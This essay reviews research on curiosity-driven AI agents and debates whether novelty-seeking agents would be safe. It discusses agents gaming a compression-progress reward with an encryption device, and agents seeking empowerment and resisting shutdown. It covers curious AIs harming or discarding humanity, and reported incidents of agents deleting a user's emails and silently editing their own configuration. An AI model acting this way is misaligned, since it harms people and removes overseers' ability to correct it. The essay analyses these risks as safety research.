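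| The improvement lasts beyond the context window, the text the model can read at one time | Clear the context, once keeping the agent's stored memory and once deleting it |
| It chooses for itself what to investigate | None |

CDE does not meet the condition on predicting the environment because its bonus depends only on the model's own text. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and stores useful programs for later, has a memory but doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions. WorldLLM meets all the conditions except choosing its own subject. It writes hypotheses about its environment in plain language, revises them as it observes more, and explores where they predict badly. A version that rewarded learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. The same problem led engineers to bonuses that require less computation.

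One reply is that language models already improve their predictions through in-context learning. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the conditions on predicting the environment and improving from observation, but they deny that it makes an agent act in order to learn or makes the learning last. Their concession weakens the claim that agents merely sample from a fixed distribution, since the distribution changes with every observation.

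### Agents that ignore the answer

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents follow up unexpected discoveries. They planted a complete solution in the environment of each task in three sets. In Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and SWE-Bench (fixing software), the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps), it was a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". Three models attempted each task ten times.

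| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

Both columns give percentages of all runs. The Terminal-Bench figures imply that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, used the solution in 46% of the runs where it came across it.

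The agents could use the solution when someone pointed it out. When told to run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs, and its success rate rose from 56% to 82%. The agents also didn't seem to suspect a trap. Another language model read their written reasoning after each missed opportunity and found no sign of suspicion. The reasoning usually either didn't mention the solution or mentioned it without any plan to look at it.

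Some results directly support Amayuelas and colleagues. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, had almost no effect on how often the agent used the planted solution. With more reasoning, the agent used it in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs, up from 11%. A prompt to investigate every file also made the agent use the solution more often, and it improved scores on the original tasks, which had no planted solution.

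However, the experiment tests whether an agent notices a shortcut, which is only a small part of curiosity. An agent could work hard to understand its environment and still leave an answer file alone, and some developers would prefer that. The models were also much weaker than the best available in late 2026. Since more reasoning made such a large difference, the percentages may not hold for newer models.

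Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, studied how models choose what to learn. In a text game, five models repeatedly picked one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe. The researchers compared them with 175 people who had played an on-screen version. People gradually explored different potions, while most models either kept making one they had already solved or performed poorly. Asking the models to reason step by step helped only a little. The game offered only six goals, so the models had little room to invent their own.

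### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues from MIT (2026) gave agents far more freedom. They placed 13 agents on separate copies of a virtual island for 30 hours and gave them no task. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the program reset the island and cleared the agent's context, but the agent kept its own notes and programs.

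The agents built towers, climbed hills, drew patterns with the cubes and went bowling with the rock. They also ran experiments. One agent noticed that a cube went unusually high when thrown during a jump, and guessed that the cube kept the speed of the jump. It tested this by throwing a cube while falling, and the cube went less high, as expected. The researchers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this.

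They then gave the 13 agents four set tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents that had never been on the island.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No time on the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
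| Throw a block onto the highest point from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The improvement came from the notes, since the model's weights never changed. To confirm this, Cloos and colleagues deleted individual techniques from some agents' notes. One agent had discovered that throwing the rock hard produces extra cubes. Without that note, it built two towers on average instead of six, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. This experiment closely resembles Amayuelas and colleagues' test for lasting improvement, except that it measures task success rather than prediction accuracy.

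Notes could also do harm. One agent recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, marked this as "verified", and never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours. Schmidhuber had warned in 1990 that a poor world model can perpetuate itself in this way.

It is less clear that the agents acted in order to learn. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored. Five other agents without that description took up a similar range of activities, although they still had a file for knowledge and techniques. The model mattered more. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 took up far fewer kinds of activity, even with the description. Some of the Claude agents' behaviour also looked more like novelty-seeking than learning. One spent 25 consecutive sessions drawing figures with cubes, each time checking its list of earlier drawings and choosing a shape that wasn't on it.

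The comparison shows that experience of the island helped, but not that free choice made the experience more useful. To test that, Cloos and colleagues would have needed to include agents that spent 30 hours acting at random or practising assigned tasks.

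## Whether agents that seek novelty would be safe

Most curious agents have explored games, grid worlds or simulated islands, where they can do little harm. Researchers disagree about what would happen if a far more capable agent explored the real world for the same kinds of reward. Some expect curiosity to make such an agent protect people, because people are interesting. Others expect it to experiment on people, or to lose interest in them and use their resources for something else.

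### Open-endedness

The most ambitious plans for such agents aim at open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to an observer. These products might be scientific papers, aircraft designs or strategies in a game. The observer has a model that predicts future products from past ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the model's expected error on product T when it has seen only the first t products. The definition sets two conditions:

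- **Novelty:** if t stays fixed, then for every future product there is a later one with a higher error.
- **Learnability:** for any given product T, the error falls as t rises.

In a table of invented errors, novelty means that the numbers rise along each row, and learnability means that they fall down each column.

| Products seen so far | Error on product 4 | Error on product 5 | Error on product 6 |
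|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

White noise fails the novelty condition because the expected error stops changing once the observer knows the probabilities. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the learnability condition because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Learnability closely resembles learning progress, because both require errors to fall with experience. But a curious agent measures its own errors, while the definition uses the errors of an observer outside the system. The novelty condition also requires that there is always more to learn.

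Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. By definition, it would solve many kinds of problem better than any human can, so it would have to find solutions that people had not foreseen. They doubt that a fixed set of human data can teach an AI to do this, because people seldom record fully how ideas and inventions develop. An AI would instead have to propose explanations, test them and build on the results, as scientists do. AlphaGo, which learned to beat the best human Go players partly by playing against itself, was open-ended in this sense, but only within one game. Another agent, AdA, was trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, but its novelty began to level off after about a month.

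The argument shows that a superhuman AI would surprise people, but not that it would keep surprising them forever. The definition also matters for safety, because a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from what it produces. Hughes and colleagues therefore want such systems to help their human observers keep up, but nobody yet knows how to build one that does.

### The optimists' case

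Schmidhuber expects curiosity to make intelligent machines take an interest in people. He told The Hindu that this interest would last as long as the machines did not understand life and civilisation (*AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, 2017). In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he added that AI scientists would want to know how they had emerged from human civilisation. *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (Scarfe, 2025) summarises another interview, in which he argued that this fascination would motivate AIs to protect life.

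Schmidhuber's own theory implies that AIs' fascination with life would end, because a subject gives no more compression progress once an agent has learned its patterns. He accepts this, and said in another interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, that AIs would lose interest in life once they understood it and would then find other AIs more interesting. He expects them to move into space, where there is far more energy and material than on Earth. In the long run, then, people's safety would depend on the AIs' having left rather than on their curiosity. He also acknowledged to The Hindu that humans have exterminated many species by accident.

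Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety plan when he launched the AI company xAI in 2023. He argued that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality.

By 2026 Musk had kept the argument but added to it. In an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, he still described xAI's mission as understanding the universe, and said that an AI with this aim would want to find out where humanity was heading. He did not expect people to stay in control of machines vastly more intelligent than themselves. He also said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, to care about expanding human consciousness. That would give the model a value chosen by its designer, which Musk had tried to avoid in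 his 2023 plan.

A more technical argument for curiosity is that it discourages cheating. An agent that maximises extrinsic reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward signal than to do its task. In 2013, Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter studied an ideal agent that seeks only information gain. Such an agent gains nothing by faking its observations. If it replaces its camera feed with a film it has made, it learns nothing about the world. Random images don't help either, because noise yields no information gain.

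This is an advantage over an agent that can gain reward from a false reading. But it protects only the agent's observations, and an agent could still rearrange the real world to get more reward from it.

### A machine for making compression progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, described how an agent might do this if its reward were compression progress. It could build a device that encrypts very simple data, such as a million zeros, with a secret 256-bit key and later reveals the key. The encrypted data looks random, so the agent needs about a million bits to record it. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the record with the key and a short instruction, which together take perhaps a thousand bits. The agent has then made about 999,000 bits of compression progress, and the device can start again with a new key.

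The agent would earn almost one bit of reward for every bit it observed, for as long as the device kept running. Scientific discovery could hardly earn it as much, because new laws of nature are hard to find. Moshe Looks made the related point in 2010 that much of what offers compression progress would not interest a person at all.

One reply is that the trick depends on the agent's limited computing power. An ideal learner could work out the key from the encrypted data, so it would gain almost nothing when the device revealed it. The encryption objection is therefore consistent with the result about faked observations, which concerns an ideal agent. But any agent that engineers could build would have limited computing power, and good encryption is designed to defeat even very powerful computers.

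A better defence is to change what the reward measures. Compression progress rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of the past. Hughes and colleagues' learnability condition instead requires earlier products to help predict later ones. The device offers endless compression progress, but it isn't open-ended by their definition, because an old key doesn't help with data encrypted under a new one.

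Scoring the agent on a fixed hidden test, as Mittal and Gupta propose, would also stop it from earning reward with an encryption device, because learning a key would not help it answer test questions on other subjects. But the agent would have no reason to investigate anything the test left out. If the designer updated the test with new questions drawn from the agent's surroundings, the agent could fill those surroundings with encryption devices and again earn reward by learning their keys.

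### Scientists and fruit flies

Even an agent that did real science might treat people badly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander replied to Musk that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. He argued that a curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people, then run simulations that use few resources instead of keeping the rest alive. Even if it found human happiness interesting, it would eventually learn enough about it and turn to other subjects.

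An agent that maximises interest would compare humanity with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy, so Musk's comparison between a planet with people and a lifeless one doesn't show that such an agent would be safe. Mowshowitz adds that it is easiest to find out where humanity is heading if it is heading nowhere.

A defender of curiosity could reply that an agent that doesn't know what it will want to study next would be unwise to destroy a unique source of information. A simulation could not fully replace real people, who may still do something unexpected, because it contains only what its maker has already understood. This gives a curious agent some reason to preserve humanity, but the reason weakens as the agent learns more. It also gives the agent no reason to let people live as they wish, since a zoo or an archive might preserve most of the information.

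Alexander also doubts that training could produce the intended kind of curiosity. An AI trained with rewards to explore jungles and send probes to distant moons might actually want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve perfect knowledge by emptying the solar system. He recommends first building AIs that follow orders. People could order such an AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it started to harm anyone, but an AI that valued only curiosity would have no reason to obey.

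### An agent that tries everything

Curiosity can also be dangerous when an agent has no wish to harm anyone. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved this for agents that explore very thoroughly. Their main theorem makes two assumptions:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal. In any environment that a computer could simulate, including environments that involve chance, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up.
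- The real environment never offers almost the maximum reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption.

Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or move permanently out of the agent's reach. For example, the agent will either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent able to act freely in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself. The theorem applies equally to a disaster for people.

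The proof works as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only a limited number of times.
2. There is a possible environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but in which one more try would bring maximum reward for ever.
3. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so in the second one it would miss that reward and would not be optimal. An agent that is optimal in every environment must therefore keep trying every plan.
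4. If a plan causes a disaster with probability at least ε each time, the chance of avoiding disaster through n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

With ε at 1%, the chance is at most 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000.

Practical agents don't meet the first assumption, because no agent with a novelty bonus is guaranteed to behave optimally in every computable environment. The bonus also shrinks, training ends, and designers can rule out some actions in advance. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an ordinary curious agent will destroy itself, but it does show that people should not want an agent to be optimal in every environment if some mistakes are permanent. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, which is true in a video game that restarts after each death but not in the real world.

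An agent can also decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives 0 but might, from some unknown time, give 1 for ever. Trying the risky action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, the expected value of one more try is below 0.46, so it should stick with the safe action. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward, may stop exploring for this reason.

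Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to gain more information. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a small simulated environment with permanent traps, it outperformed both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. However, the proof applies to an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, and the method is only as safe as the mentor.

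### Rewarding control means rewarding power

Many safety researchers worry that an AI would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. An agent rewarded for empowerment has a more direct reason to seek it. For an agent in an open cell of a grid, losing two of the four moves cuts empowerment from 2 bits to 1, and a shutdown cuts it to zero. An agent that maximises empowerment over time therefore has a reason to prevent both.

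Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that even AIXI, which has no explicit reward for control, maximises empowerment as a result of learning to act optimally. Their equations show only that as a learning version of AIXI improves, its estimate of empowerment approaches the true value for its situation, not that it chooses situations where the true value is high. They report no experiments. The case against rewarding empowerment follows from the definition of empowerment, so it doesn't depend on this result.

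Designers could reduce the agent's incentive to gain power in the real world by giving empowerment a small weight or using it only in simulations, but a small weight would not remove that incentive.

### Novelty and control

Even with a harmless reward, an open-ended process may be hard to steer. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what a designer wants, what the process favours, and what the resulting agents want. Biological evolution favours survival and reproduction, but it produced people who use birth control. A designer who wanted as many offspring as possible would consider this a failure of control. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the same divergence from evolution's pressures also produced much that people value, including art, justice and intellectual life.

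The biological evidence on control is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what an open-ended process has made. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and did great ecological damage. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether people can reconcile creativity with control. They propose experiments that could help, such as copying an open-ended system partway through a run and measuring how far the copies diverge.

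Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that one-off safety tests are unreliable for open-ended systems. By definition, such a system keeps producing things that are harder to predict for an observer who stops learning, so it could pass a test today and produce something dangerous later. They also argue that no open-ended system can maximise speed, novelty and safety at once.

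Their point about testing is sound, but unpredictable products are not necessarily harmful. Because the products are learnable, an observer who keeps watching will also get better at predicting what comes next. The definition therefore supports the continuous monitoring that Sheth and colleagues recommend more than it supports the idea that control is impossible. They also suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour known to be safe and limiting how much each new product may differ from the last.

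The incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite as early signs of problems that open-ended agents could have are weak evidence about curiosity. In one, an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular system for running AI agents, started deleting a user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. The agent had run short of working memory, and the program had discarded an instruction to ask before acting. In another, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. The first agent was pursuing a task it had been given, and nothing suggests that either agent received a reward for novelty. The incidents show the dangers of autonomy, memory loss and self-modification, which can also arise in agents without curiosity.

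### Where the two sides disagree

Whether interest leads to care depends on what else an agent values. When The Hindu asked Schmidhuber if machines could learn morals, he compared them to curious children whose parents punish them for burning ants with a lens. In his example, an outside penalty protects the ants from the children's curiosity. This supports Alexander's view that curiosity can't be the whole safety plan, as do Musk's instructions to Grok.

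Another disagreement is over whether an agent maximising a curiosity reward would do something like science. Rewarding compression progress gives an agent no lasting reason to watch white noise, but the agent can still exploit encrypted zeros. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would similarly give an enormous reward for something people would find very boring. A weak agent may never find it, so good behaviour in small experiments is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would behave.

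The two sides also differ on whether people can keep exploration within limits. Mentors, simulations and monitoring all restrict what an agent can try, and Schmidhuber argues that AIs that aren't free to set their own goals will be less intelligent than those that are. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that attempts to ensure all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", because once a recipe for self-improving AI is public, users will give their AIs many different goals. If he is right, a safe way to explore wouldn't protect people unless everyone who built a powerful agent used it.
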